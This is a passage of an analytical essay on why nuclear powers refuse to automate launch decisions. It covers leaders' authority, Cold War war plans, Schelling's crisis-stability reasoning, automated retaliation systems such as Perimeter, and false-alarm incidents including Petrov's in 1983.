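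Voters would add to leaders' reluctance. Singer expects a public outcry against any proposal to put AI in charge, and he thinks that even preparing to rebuild the command system for this would end a democratic leader's career. He cites a figure that 3% of Americans believe people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". Authoritarian leaders don't face the same voters, but he thinks they are even less willing to hand important decisions to anyone or anything else.

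Singer also thinks the military benefit would be too small to outweigh the political drawbacks. In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in four weeks, and AI helped them and their Israeli allies track targets and assign strikes. Nuclear planners need much less of this help because their plans mostly cover large targets chosen in advance. Singer therefore thinks Biden and Xi found it easy to agree on human control in 2024, because neither would ever have considered the alternative.

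The history of that understanding only partly supports Singer. American defence officials apparently had no plans that they would have had to abandon, but Washington needed about two years to get a Chinese statement, so the wording was harder to obtain than he implies. If he is right that the promise required neither government to give anything up, it is poor evidence of how either would act if automation became attractive.

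His claim about voters has weaker support. The 3% figure concerns general trust in information from AI, and a person could distrust a chatbot's answers but favour a simple mechanism for retaliation. Voters also cannot punish a plan that the government keeps secret, as it did with Furtherance. Allen (1948), in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Public Affairs (Allen)*, warned that Americans might even force a reluctant president to use atomic weapons to shorten a war and save their soldiers. This warning makes public opinion look like a less dependable safeguard, but it does not refute Singer, because the public could demand a strike and still insist that a person order it.

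### China's chairman and the army's shopping list

Singer cites China as evidence that autocrats guard the decision closely. The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, works under the "chairman responsibility system". The chairman directs the commission's work and the other members assist him, but they do not decide by majority vote. According to Singer, the authority to command or launch nuclear weapons therefore rests solely with the chairman, who is also the general secretary of the Communist Party. Lewis and Tertrais were less certain of this in 2019. If Singer is right, a launch computer would take power from one man, who could forbid the army to build it.

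Singer also cites *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the Chinese armed forces. He writes that projects using AI for nuclear decisions "did not feature once". The researchers, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, collected public notices from 2023 and 2024 in which the PLA invited companies to bid. They identified the AI-related notices with keyword searches and a language model, and read a large subset themselves.

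The absence is Singer's observation, since Probasco and colleagues do not discuss nuclear decisions. They also did not count requests by military task, because many notices gave too little detail. Their collection has no classified documents, and they found no requests for major weapons systems in it. Most of the notices they analysed, which concerned command, sensing and targeting (C5ISRT), had fairly small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. The PLA wrote the notices largely to reach commercial firms outside the traditional defence industry.

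If China had a secret programme to automate its nuclear command, it would be very unlikely to advertise the work to such firms, so the lack of any mention in these notices is very weak evidence that no programme exists. It may count for a little, because the PLA was surprisingly open about other sensitive work, including tools for tracking satellites and for offensive cyber operations. But the study cannot show that China has no interest in automating nuclear decisions.

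Some of the PLA's requests are more relevant to nuclear decisions than Singer's summary suggests. The PLA asked for software that would gather news and social media, predict political events and support strategic decisions. Such a system could shape what Chinese leaders believe during a nuclear crisis, even if the notice never used the word "nuclear". Chinese specialists also discuss the nuclear uses of AI directly, and a policy brief by Yuan (2026) reviews their debate about the benefits and risks. This evidence is consistent with Singer's claim that Xi would keep the final decision, but it shows that people in China have considered how AI might affect that decision.

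### A person who can answer for the choice

One argument for leaving the decision to political leaders is that a nuclear strike could kill millions of people, so someone should be able to give reasons for it and take the blame if the reasons were bad. A president can explain an order to Congress, a court or the survivors, whereas a program can at most produce a log of the conditions it evaluated as true. Russia made a similar point about responsibility in its comment to the UN on AI weapons.

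The law of armed conflict makes the argument more specific. It requires an attack to serve a military need, distinguish between military targets and civilians, and avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. The last requirement in particular calls for a judgement about the specific attack. General Robert Kehler, a former head of STRATCOM, has written that American officers must obey legal orders from a competent authority. The Congressional Research Service expects that doubts about an order's legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to outright refusal. An automated launch would leave no opportunity for either consultation or a changed order, unless lawyers had foreseen the circumstances and reviewed the program in advance.

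The leader who switched on an automated launch system would still be responsible for what it did, along with those who designed it, just as a homeowner who rigs a shotgun to fire at burglars has to answer for the injuries even if he was asleep when it went off. But nobody would have judged whether this particular strike, on this evidence and against these people, was justified. Anyone who thinks responsibility only requires somebody to blame can accept automated launch, but the argument against delegation has force for those who think a person must weigh a decision to kill on this scale at the time. No treaty expressly settles the question for nuclear launch.

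The argument explains what states have done only if leaders feel this responsibility. Truman evidently did. In a speech he drafted in December 1945, he called the use of the bomb "the most terrible decision a man ever had to make" and added that "the President had to decide". Although that burden might have made him glad to let someone else make the next decision, he kept the power himself as a way of making sure that nobody used the bomb lightly. He told the Atomic Energy Commission that he never wanted to give such an order again.

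### When leaders fear that they will not survive

Presidents from Eisenhower onward nevertheless authorized commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under some conditions. They set aside the principle that Truman had defended against Forrestal because they feared an attack could kill or cut off the president before he could order a response. This would be hard to explain if leaders cared only about keeping the decision for themselves.

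A defender of the view can reply that predelegation takes very little power from a living leader. The president still decides whenever he can be reached, and he can withdraw the permission at any time, as American presidents eventually did. Their decision to withdraw it suggests they had granted it reluctantly.

The view that the decision belongs to political leaders explains why a president would not let a computer overrule him, but it gives him little reason to refuse one that would act only after his death. He would approve the conditions for launch, decide when to switch the computer on and be free to switch it off. After his death it would carry out his wishes, much as a British prime minister's letter of last resort does, but without depending on a submarine commander's willingness to obey. A leader who wanted above all to control the decision might find this attractive.

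Soviet leaders faced almost exactly this choice with Perimeter. Most of the testimony indicates that they rejected the automatic version and kept a crew in the bunker. Danilevich, the General Staff adviser, gave practical reasons, including the danger of automatic triggers, but did not say that such triggers would have infringed the general secretary's authority. Fear of a mistaken launch explains this refusal better than the leaders' wish to keep their authority.

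### Whether an autocrat would trust a machine more than his officers

Singer thinks autocrats are the least likely to automate launch decisions. The political scientist Michael Horowitz has argued that some may have more reason to, because a ruler who distrusts his officers may prefer a machine. A dictator may fear both a foreign decapitation strike and a coup. If he authorizes a general to retaliate in his absence, he protects himself against the foreign strike but gives a possible rival control of nuclear weapons. If he keeps all the authority to himself, the general is less dangerous, but killing the dictator might prevent retaliation. A machine seems to solve both problems, since it cannot take part in a coup and would still carry out his orders after his death.

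Probasco and colleagues offer some evidence of distrust in China, suggesting that the PLA may want AI decision support partly because it lacks confidence in its officers' decision-making. But this evidence concerns the officers' competence, while Horowitz's argument depends at least as much on their loyalty. Decision-support software also leaves a weak commander in his post, whereas an automated launch system would remove him from the decision.

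A suspicious ruler would still have to trust the engineers who wrote the machine's code, the technicians who maintained its sensors and links, and whoever guarded the switch. Any of them might disable the machine or, worse, add a hidden condition for launch. A ruler who could not read the code would have to trust other specialists to check it. A disloyal programmer might compromise the whole system, whereas one disloyal officer in a launch crew can usually do only limited damage because others must act with him.

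Horowitz could reply that the ruler can vet the builders, divide the work between teams and watch them for years in peacetime, but would learn whether his officers were willing to retaliate only after war had begun. This is an advantage if he mainly worries that officers will refuse. It helps less against sabotage, because nobody can rehearse a full nuclear retaliation to see whether the system works as promised. A dictator who trusts nobody would probably distrust the programmers too. The machine appeals most to a dictator with a few loyal engineers and a large officer corps that he doubts.

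So far the record does not clearly support Horowitz. North Korea fits his description best. It has one man in charge, good reason to fear decapitation and a law on automatic retaliation, but officers rather than computers would probably carry out that retaliation. The Soviet leadership apparently decided against full automation. Two cases, one of them poorly documented, cannot establish a rule about autocrats. Singer and Horowitz also disagree less than they seem to, because Singer mostly describes what a ruler would allow while alive, and the motive Horowitz identifies is strongest for retaliation after the ruler's death.

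### What the view predicts

If leaders refuse to delegate launch decisions because those decisions are theirs to make, better computers should not change their minds. Singer accepts this, saying that AI systems will not take over the decision in the future either. Explanations based on computers' errors or poor grasp of strategy imply instead that the refusal should weaken as those faults disappear.

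If this view is right, leaders should also resist sharing the decision with other people. Leaders who feared an accidental launch would have reason to require a second official's consent, because that official might notice a mistake, but leaders protecting their own authority would object to the official as much as to the computer. American presidents have kept their sole authority to order a launch despite repeated proposals to limit it, which supports this view. The more collective arrangements in India, Pakistan and Israel fit it less well.

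A leader who cares only about having the last word has no reason to limit the software that informs him. The sentence that Biden and Xi agreed on is consistent with this, since it leaves out advice and warnings. The joint pledge by the United States, Britain and France fits less well, because it also covers "informing" the decision. Those governments would not have needed to promise that merely to protect the authority of a president or prime minister.

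## The view that a machine can retaliate but cannot conduct strategy

Another explanation for the refusal is that a nuclear war would present choices that nobody could settle in advance, so states keep people in charge to make them. Retaliation can follow a rule that an engineer could program: if a nuclear attack happens, fire these missiles at these targets. But strategy means choosing whether to strike at all, what to hit, how hard, and when to stop, and each choice depends on what the adversary wants and how it reacted to the previous one.

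The explanation works only if leaders want those choices. A government that planned to answer any attack with its entire arsenal would lose little by letting a computer do it. The United States nearly had such a policy in the 1950s, and its presidents then spent about three decades trying to abandon it.

### One plan for every war

President Eisenhower's policy of massive retaliation aimed to deter nuclear and non-nuclear attacks on American allies by threatening nuclear damage that would outweigh any gain. At first, each armed service had its own nuclear war plan, whose only option was massive destruction, according to *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. In 1960 the services merged their plans into the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP).

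The first version, SIOP-62, took effect in April 1961. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) reconstructs it from declassified documents. In retaliation for a Soviet attack, the forces on alert would have delivered 1,706 nuclear weapons against 725 targets in the Soviet Union, China and allied states. A full strike launched first, on warning of a coming Soviet attack, would have used more than 3,200. The targets included at least 130 cities. The writer Fred Kaplan, who saw the Navy's files before the government closed them again, put the deaths from the alert force alone at 175 million.

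The plan changed little with how the war had started. A president had to give the order, but after that he had very little left to decide. The commandant of the Marine Corps objected that the plan put communist countries on a single list, whether or not they were at war with the United States. The historian David Rosenberg compared it to the Schlieffen Plan, Germany's notoriously inflexible war plan of 1914.

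Military planners made the plan this rigid because they had to coordinate bombers, submarines and land-based missiles in one operation. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy in 1961 that the plan did this well, and in 1969 the Joint Chiefs were still arguing that changes would weaken it.

### Presidents ask for something smaller

Kos and Gibbons asked the same questions about every administration from Truman to Biden, including what each president thought of nuclear weapons and whether he ever considered using them. They found that most presidents were horrified by the existing plans. In 1958, after hearing a study that assumed one weapon on every Soviet city of more than 25,000 people, Eisenhower said there was "a human limit" to the devastation people could endure. He later said that his first report on SIOP-62 frightened the devil out of him. Kennedy remarked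 after a briefing, "And we call ourselves the human race." The first President Bush asked why the country needed so many weapons.

Presidents also asked for alternatives. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told Kennedy that, after some initial conventional attacks, the fighting would escalate to all-out nuclear war. Kennedy's strategy of flexible response called for many ways of countering the Soviet Union, and under his pressure the planners produced SIOP-63. It had several attack options and "withholds", which let a president spare a particular country or type of target. Burr recounts that one insider later described the plan as "five choices for massive retaliation".

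President Nixon received his first SIOP briefing a week after taking office in 1969. The smallest option he was offered used 1,750 weapons, according to Kos and Gibbons. The Office of the Historian's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*, a government review from later in his presidency, puts the smallest option in recent versions at 2,500 warheads. Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, asked how anyone could rationally decide to kill 80 million people. He also worried about "our being paralyzed in a crisis" without a smaller plan, according to History News Network.

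In January 1974 Nixon signed NSDM-242, a directive that ordered the military to prepare limited nuclear options, strikes much smaller than the SIOP's. A summary of the proposal in Foreign Relations of the United States, the State Department's documentary history, gives their purpose as "terminating war on terms acceptable to the U.S." at the lowest feasible level of conflict. The strikes were to have clear boundaries to help prevent escalation, and the large options would remain in case that failed. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023) argues that the 1974 framework has lasted to the present.

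The military was slow to comply. The SIOP issued in 1976 contained no limited options, and President Carter had to ask again in 1980. Civilian officials who asked how the planners had built the SIOP typically waited months before being told they had "no need to know". Kos and Gibbons credit a Pentagon team under Franklin Miller, which got access in 1985, with giving President Reagan truly limited options. Burr dates the first fundamental changes to the late 1970s.

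Presidents of both parties kept asking for more choices than a single fixed response would have given them. Kissinger wanted smaller options partly because they would make more believable threats. Kos and Gibbons suggest, only as a plausible guess, that presidents also shrank from responsibility for millions of deaths. These presidents were not thinking about computers, and a program can store ten attack options as easily as one. Their requests therefore count against automation only if choosing among the options takes judgement at the time.

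### War as bargaining

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling treated war as a form of bargaining in which each side uses the prospect of further harm to influence the other. The book's chapter *The Diplomacy of Violence* distinguishes brute force from the power to hurt. Brute force succeeds when an army uses it, for instance to take a hill. The power to hurt is "most successful when held in reserve", because the victim can still avoid the damage by giving in.

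Suppose that country A has suffered a nuclear strike and can destroy 20 of country B's cities. If A destroys all 20 at once, B's leaders can no longer save them by stopping and have little reason to hold back their remaining missiles. If A instead hits one military base and warns that the cities are next, B's leaders can still save all 20 by stopping. For the threat to work, B must believe that A will strike again if the war goes on and will hold back if it ends.

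American policy drew on some of this reasoning. In June 1962 McNamara proposed aiming at the enemy's forces rather than its civilians, to give an opponent "the strongest imaginable incentive to refrain from striking our own cities". In extracts in Isegoria's *We are dealing with a process that is inherently frantic* (2026), Schelling calls living cities under this approach "hostages". A declassified policy document in the National Security Archive likewise refers to holding vital enemy targets hostage. Burr's *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* (2005) describes how, by Nixon's time, a president could also withhold attacks on the command centres in Moscow and Beijing to keep lines of communication open.

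Those command centres matter because ending a war takes people on both sides who can make and keep a bargain. Another set of extracts, Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), includes Schelling's example of Japan in 1945, when the United States wanted a Japanese government that could still order its soldiers on the Pacific islands to surrender. According to Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines*, Schelling held that the two sides may bargain, openly or tacitly, over which weapons they use and who takes part, as well as over the terms of an armistice.

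A computer that launches when it loses contact with the leadership would act just when its own side might have nobody left to bargain. Its programmers could instruct it to spare cities in the first round. But to bargain after that, it would need to recognise an offer and judge whether the offer was sincere. It would also need the authority to commit its country to a ceasefire, which intelligence alone would not give it, though a government could in principle.

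Schelling's critics doubt that force sends messages this clearly. Lawyers, Guns & Money (2005), a politics blog, calls his conclusions "dead wrong" because he assumed that both sides would interpret an attack the same way. In its example, American bombers destroy a quarter of Hanoi, and the North Vietnamese are supposed to understand what sparing the rest means. Leaders who had just lost a city to a nuclear weapon might be even less able to see the attack as restrained.

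American officials also disagreed about whether a nuclear war could be kept limited. A few weeks after the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy told Denmark's foreign minister that there was no way to prevent escalation once anyone decided to use nuclear weapons. In 1969 an Air Force general, Richard Yudkin, argued that the pressures against an all-out attack would stay stronger than the pressures for one in both Moscow and Washington. No war has tested either opinion. If Kennedy was right, there may be little strategy to conduct after the first exchange, and a person's advantage over a program would lie mostly in deciding whether to fire.

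### One rule and four explosions

A simple rule shows what that first decision involves. The computer launches if a nuclear explosion occurs on the country's territory and contact with the leadership is lost. This is roughly how Perimeter would work without the officers in the bunker. Four quite different events could meet both conditions.

In a full attack, hundreds of warheads land and the capital is among the first places hit. The system then launches, as its designers intended. But the launch rule does not specify whom to strike, so the designers must either add a way to identify the attacker or choose the target years beforehand.

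If terrorists set off a smuggled nuclear bomb in a port while a fault had cut the government's communications, the computer would launch against a state that may have had nothing to do with the attack. A president who regained contact an hour later would have wanted investigators to find out where the bomb came from. The two conditions are also not independent checks, because the bomb might cause the fault by damaging electronics and power lines.

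A weapons accident could have the same result. The Defense Department has reported 32 "broken arrow" accidents, its term for events such as the accidental launch, detonation or loss of a nuclear weapon. None is known to have produced a nuclear explosion. If one did so close enough to the capital to cut off the leadership, a computer following the rule would attack another country in response to an accident with its own country's weapon.

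In a final scenario, an adversary losing a conventional war fires one nuclear weapon at an air base and then broadcasts an offer to stop. The strike temporarily cuts the leadership's communication links. A president might accept the offer, retaliate with one nuclear weapon, or refuse and fight on with conventional weapons. The computer launches everything because the offer is not among its inputs.

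The programmers could add conditions to deal with each case, but every addition would open a gap elsewhere:

| Extra condition | What it would help to prevent | What could then go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least ten explosions | Launch after a terrorist bomb, an accident or a single strike | An adversary kills the leadership with fewer than ten weapons and suffers no retaliation |
| Sensors confirm incoming missiles | Launch after a terrorist bomb or an accident | A weapon that arrives undetected gets no answer |
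| Several hours' wait | Launch during a short communications failure | Further attacks destroy the missiles or their launch links |
| No launch while an offer to stop stands | Launch after a single strike and a genuine offer | The adversary sends false offers to gain time |

The American Furtherance orders had a similar defect. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, found that they required full retaliation against both the Soviet Union and China, regardless of which one had attacked, and even if the attack was conventional or accidental.

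The National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968) record why President Johnson's advisers wanted to change the orders. Defense Secretary Clark Clifford pointed out that an attack might be accidental. He recommended allowing a limited response, against one country rather than both, and answering a conventional attack with conventional weapons. National security adviser Walt Rostow called the old arrangement "dangerous."

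This is good evidence that informed people found a fixed rule too crude, even one carried out by officers who might have hesitated. But Johnson's advisers still used advance instructions, and wrote better ones that left commanders more room to judge what had happened.

### Vague threats and exact triggers

Leaders usually avoid stating exactly what would make them use nuclear weapons. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein that if he used chemical or biological weapons, or destroyed Kuwait's oil installations, Americans would demand "the strongest possible response". In 2003 a reporter asked George W. Bush's chief of staff whether the United States might use nuclear weapons against Iraq. He replied that he was "not going to put anything on the table or off the table".

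This deliberate ambiguity has two main advantages. First, an adversary who doesn't know the exact threshold may stay further away from it rather than going right up to it. Second, the leader can decide later what a "terrible price" means, whereas a president who has promised nuclear retaliation for a particular act must either carry it out or show that the promise was empty. The disadvantage is that an adversary may guess wrong and cross a line that the leader was serious about.

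Software needs a definite trigger because, for any given set of inputs, it must either launch or hold. This would also be true of an advanced AI system that weighed context instead of checking a short list of conditions. A government could keep the trigger secret, so an adversary might remain as uncertain as before. But the leader could no longer wait until the crisis to decide, because someone would have had to settle beforehand how many explosions or how long a silence would justify a launch.

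The American debate over launch on warning shows how a person can keep an option open without committing to it. In 1979 the SIOP had recently added this option for land-based missiles, and its defenders valued it for keeping Moscow "uncertain", according to the National Security Archive. William Odom, an officer on the White House staff, objected that the warning systems were "just not good enough". A president could let Moscow worry about the option while privately sharing Odom's doubts. If a computer had controlled the missiles, its designers would have had to decide how reliable a warning must be to trigger a launch.

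### Leaders also work from prepared plans

A sceptic can reply that human leaders do not really conduct strategy either. A president with ten minutes chooses from a book of plans written by others. The historian William Manchester wrote that the version that followed Kennedy to Dallas in 1963 had coloured cartoons, so that a military aide could quickly tell the president how many millions would die under "Retaliation Able, Retaliation Baker, Retaliation Charlie". Carter asked for his options on a single sheet of paper. For much of the Cold War every option was an enormous attack, whatever presidents had requested. A study that Nixon's White House ordered in 1969 found that the United States could carry out a preplanned attack well but lacked the command centres to direct a limited nuclear war.

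Leaders also leave conditional instructions, as Johnson did with Furtherance and British prime ministers do in their letters of last resort. These too can outlast the situation they were written for. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner 2020) considers a president who orders a small nuclear strike while leaving the White House by helicopter. Fearing that communications will fail, the president also authorises further strikes, and crews receive the codes that unlock more weapons. If the fighting then pauses, the crews still have those codes. Replacing them often takes a full day at a missile base and longer for submarines, some of which may need days or weeks to return to port. Blair and colleagues conclude that no command system can be both flexible enough for a limited nuclear war and secure against unauthorised launch, so the United States should rely less on limited strikes.

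Those who think strategy needs a person can answer that a president given a menu of plans still has to judge what has happened and whether any plan suits it, and can choose none. Planners were also meant to develop the plans through a long exchange with political leaders. According to a memo in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1977–1980, Volume IV, National Security Policy*, limited options require "repeated interaction" between the two. In practice the exchange often failed, but presidents treated that as a fault to correct.

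Conditional instructions also work differently when a person receives them. Orders to the Strategic Air Command, in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, allowed retaliation against "the enemy identified as responsible for the attack" and limited nuclear use to "circumstances of grave necessity". A commander could act on those phrases by asking what his colleagues knew and forming a view, whereas a programmer would have to replace them with measurable conditions. Similarly, the crews that Blair and colleagues worry about would be able to fire again, but could hear of a ceasefire and decide not to.

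This reply is persuasive for a limited war or an attack of uncertain origin, where a leader would have something to find out or someone to negotiate with. It is much weaker for a massive attack that has already killed the leadership and destroyed the country's cities. By then there might be nobody to accept an offer and little left to protect by making one. Having a computer follow a fixed rule would then sacrifice little strategy, provided it could distinguish such an attack from a smuggled bomb, an accident or a single strike.

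## The view that automatic launch would make crises more dangerous

Critics of automated launch doubt that any computer could reliably tell a full-scale attack from everything else. They also argue that even if one nearly always could, automated launch would make crises more dangerous. An adversary who knows that a computer may fire on its own has another reason to fear an attack, and a government that fears an attack may decide to strike first. On this view, states refuse automated launch because it would undermine crisis stability.

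### Fear of the other side's fear

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational opponents could end up in a war that neither wanted because each worried about the other's worries. He later made the paper a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), first published in 1960. The chapter begins with a man who takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the man is about to, and the man may shoot because he expects the burglar to think so.

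When Schelling worked the problem out mathematically, the result was less alarming than the story. He assumed that each side has some chance of attacking when it shouldn't, for instance because a leader is irrational or someone makes a mistake, and that both sides know these chances. In his example, a 20% chance on each side doesn't change what a rational leader should do, because both sides still do better by holding back and both know it. If the chance on one side rises above 50%, the other side should attack in self-defence, and the first, knowing this, should attack too. The long chain of "he thinks that I think" doesn't make an attack more likely, because both sides can ignore the original chances unless they are already high enough to cause one.

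### When striking first looks better

A simpler version of the calculation needs only three quantities. F is the loss a state expects if it strikes first, S is the loss it expects if the other side strikes first, and p is its estimate of the chance that the other side is about to strike. If there is no war, it loses nothing. A state that strikes loses F. A state that waits has a chance p of losing S, so its expected loss is p × S. Striking first therefore looks better when:

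p × S > F, or p > F/S

Suppose, for illustration, that S is 100. If most of the adversary's missiles would survive a surprise attack and hit back, F might be 90, and striking first would look better only to a leader who thought an attack more than 90% likely. If a surprise attack would destroy most of those missiles, F might be 40, and the threshold would fall to 40%. A leader who put the chance of an attack at 50% would have an expected loss of 50 from waiting, and so would hold back if F were 90 but strike if it were 40.

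Daniel Ellsberg called this threshold the "critical risk" in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). He was then an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. Schelling expressed the same idea as odds, by comparing the loss from attacking by mistake with the loss from wrongly holding back. When F is 90 and S is 100, those losses are 90 and 10, so a leader would need odds of nine to one that an attack was coming, which is again 90%.

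Ellsberg used the threshold to show how a new weapon could make its owner less safe. His example was a proposal to put American missiles in Europe at fixed, unprotected sites. The Soviet Union could easily destroy them in a surprise attack, so they would barely increase F, its loss from striking first. But they would greatly increase S, its loss if the United States struck first, and so lower the Soviet threshold. The missiles would also give the United States more to gain from a first strike, so Soviet leaders might raise their estimate of p. Submarines had the opposite effect, since they would survive to retaliate without adding much to an American first strike.

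The formula reduces a nuclear war to one number and leaves out how much a leader might dread starting it. It also includes only two choices, although a worried leader might telephone the adversary or send bombers to other airfields. It is more useful for seeing which way a change pushes leaders than for predicting what they will do.

### RAND's stability index

RAND researchers Kent, DeValk and Thaler turned a similar comparison into a way of grading nuclear forces in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (1988). They defined first-strike stability as a condition in which neither superpower thinks the other has a motive to strike first in a crisis. They found no undue instability in the forces of the time, and concluded that reducing the number of weapons would do little for stability and might harm it, because the types of weapons and how they were based mattered more than the totals.

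Glenn Kent and David Thaler developed the method further in RAND's *First-Strike Stability* (1989). As strategists usually describe it, their index divides each side's cost of striking first by its cost of being struck first, then multiplies the two results. In the terms used above, this is one side's F/S times the other's. If F is 90 and S is 100 for both sides, the index is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If F is 40 for both, it falls to 0.16. A higher number means a more stable pair of forces. Kent and Thaler (1990) applied the method to missile defences in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* and concluded that nationwide defences built in competition with the other side's missiles would generally erode stability. In the simpler formula, a defence that could stop a weakened retaliation would lower F for the side that owned it.

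The index has no term for p, so it measures how much the weapons tempt a leader to strike first but not how frightened the leader is. A false report of 200 incoming missiles would raise p within seconds but leave the index unchanged. Another RAND study of the period therefore proposed using models of how national leaders make decisions to explore the problem.

### How automation changes the calculation

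Suppose country A is thinking about attacking country B, and B installs a computer that will retaliate even if B's leaders die. If A had hoped to prevent retaliation by killing those leaders, this makes its position worse. A's F might rise from 40 to 80, and its threshold from 40% to 80%. But A must also consider that B's computer might launch by mistake. If this raises A's estimate of p from 30% to 50%, A goes from 10 percentage points below its threshold to 30 below, so the crisis has become more stable.

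If B already had submarines that could retaliate, the same computer might raise A's F only from 88 to 90. With the same rise in p, A would move from 58 points below its threshold to 40 points below it. Automation stabilizes a crisis most when retaliation would otherwise be in real doubt, while for a state with secure forces it mostly adds a way for war to start.

The distance from the threshold also accounts only for wars that A chooses to start. If A's higher estimate is right, B's computer has made a nuclear war 20 percentage points more likely even if A never considers striking first. The numbers are invented and far too high for any real system, but an automated system can deter deliberate attacks and still be more dangerous overall because of its mistakes.

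The country that installs the computer may also feel less pressure to fire on a doubtful warning, which was Yarynich's argument for Perimeter. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) cites former Soviet officers who said the system was meant to influence Soviet leaders rather than American ones. Because the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, the system could not make American leaders expect greater losses from a first strike.

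Automation can also leave less time for talks. Someone who receives a frightening report can call the other capital and hold off launching for as long as the answer seems believable. A computer would wait only as long as its designers had programmed it to. An adversary that thinks the computer has made an error has to find someone who can switch it off.

### How warning systems can multiply fear

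Schelling found that warning systems could make each side more afraid of the other, although the rational leaders he described did not have that effect on each other. The people who set up a warning system have to decide how much evidence to require before treating something as an attack. If they require very little, they will rarely miss a real attack but will often mistake harmless objects for one. Schelling's example was a seagull that looks like a bomber. A state that becomes more afraid will accept weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its adversary then has more to fear and accepts weaker evidence too.

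The risk of a mistaken attack could build up as each side reacts to the other. Suppose each side starts with a 1% chance of attacking by mistake during a crisis, then adds half of the other side's current chance. Both end up at 2%, because the original 1% plus half of 2% is 2%. If each side adds nine-tenths of the other's chance, both end up at 10%. If each adds all of it, the chances keep rising.

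Schelling pointed out that both sides would be safer if they agreed to demand more evidence. But neither could easily check that the other had kept the agreement, because the important part of a warning system is its rule for interpreting signals, which is less visible than the equipment. In an automated launch system, that rule would be software, and it would matter more because making the warning system more sensitive would cause more mistaken launches instead of more false alarms for people to reject.

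Some states have reasons to set an automatic system to launch on weaker evidence of an attack. Horowitz and colleagues report that Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm, because they fear that American weapons could destroy China's nuclear forces with little warning. American officials worry more about false alarms. In the magazine article *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling proposed building forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory". A state whose missiles can survive an attack can wait for better evidence.

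### Whether frightened states really strike first

There is only modest historical support for the theory of reciprocal fear. The political scientist Dan Reiter looked at wars between states since 1816 and found just three that began mainly because one side expected an attack and wanted to strike first: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War, and the Six-Day War of 1967. Leaders have often feared an attack and waited anyway. No state has started a nuclear war for this reason, but there have been so few nuclear crises that this is weaker evidence than it may appear.

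Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran wargames with 580 players and published the results in 2023. Players who feared that hackers could disable their nuclear command system did not rush to use nuclear weapons, but the fear made them more willing to predelegate or automate launch. Players who believed they could hack the other side's system attacked its nuclear forces more aggressively.

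Wargames are limited evidence, since the players are not presidents and their mistakes kill nobody. But the results suggest that the usual account may put events in the wrong order. Fear may lead a state to automate its retaliation long before it leads to a first strike, and the danger would then come from the automated system's later actions.

### Four false warnings

Warning systems have reported nuclear attacks that were not happening on several occasions. Four of these are well documented, though not equally well.

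On 9 November 1979, screens at American command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The realistic data came from a test scenario that had been loaded by mistake. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, and none had detected a launch. They ended the alarm after about six minutes, but fighters had already taken off, and the president's emergency command aircraft had left without him. Within days, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Carter that such errors were extremely dangerous. A false alarm in one country can therefore raise the other's estimate of the chance of being attacked, even if nobody launches.

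On 3 June 1980 the screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles coming from submarines and, seconds later, many more. Bomber crews started their engines. The warning staff at NORAD told Strategic Air Command that the sensors had detected nothing. The numbers on the screens kept changing, and screens at different command centres showed different attacks. A failed computer chip was putting false numbers into messages that should have reported zero missiles. The same fault caused another alarm three days later.

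Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated both American failures. They concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people had recognised the computers' errors and prevented any irreversible step. This is a strong argument against removing those people, although they had working sensors to consult and no real attack to confuse them.

The third and most famous case occurred shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre near Moscow. A satellite system called Oko reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Horowitz and colleagues describe a siren and a large red screen that flashed "launch" and "missile strike". The system gave the report its highest confidence level. Petrov told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the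 false alarm.

Petrov later said he had thought the chance of a real attack was about 50% and had "a funny feeling in my gut". His more specific reasons for doubt were that the United States would hardly start a nuclear war with only five missiles, that the satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launch. The last is a simple comparison of sensors, but the first two required him to think about what an American president might want and how his own equipment could fail.

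It is uncertain whether Petrov prevented a war. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) gives the usual account that a Soviet strike would have been almost certain if he had reported the attack as real. But he had no power to launch anything. His superiors, the General Staff and the political leaders would all have had to act on his report, and the radars would soon have failed to confirm it. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that no single person could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because any decision required confirmation from several sources. Russia has an interest in defending its system, though, and much of what outsiders know comes from what Petrov recalled years later. He correctly rejected a false alarm under great pressure, but nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had endorsed it.

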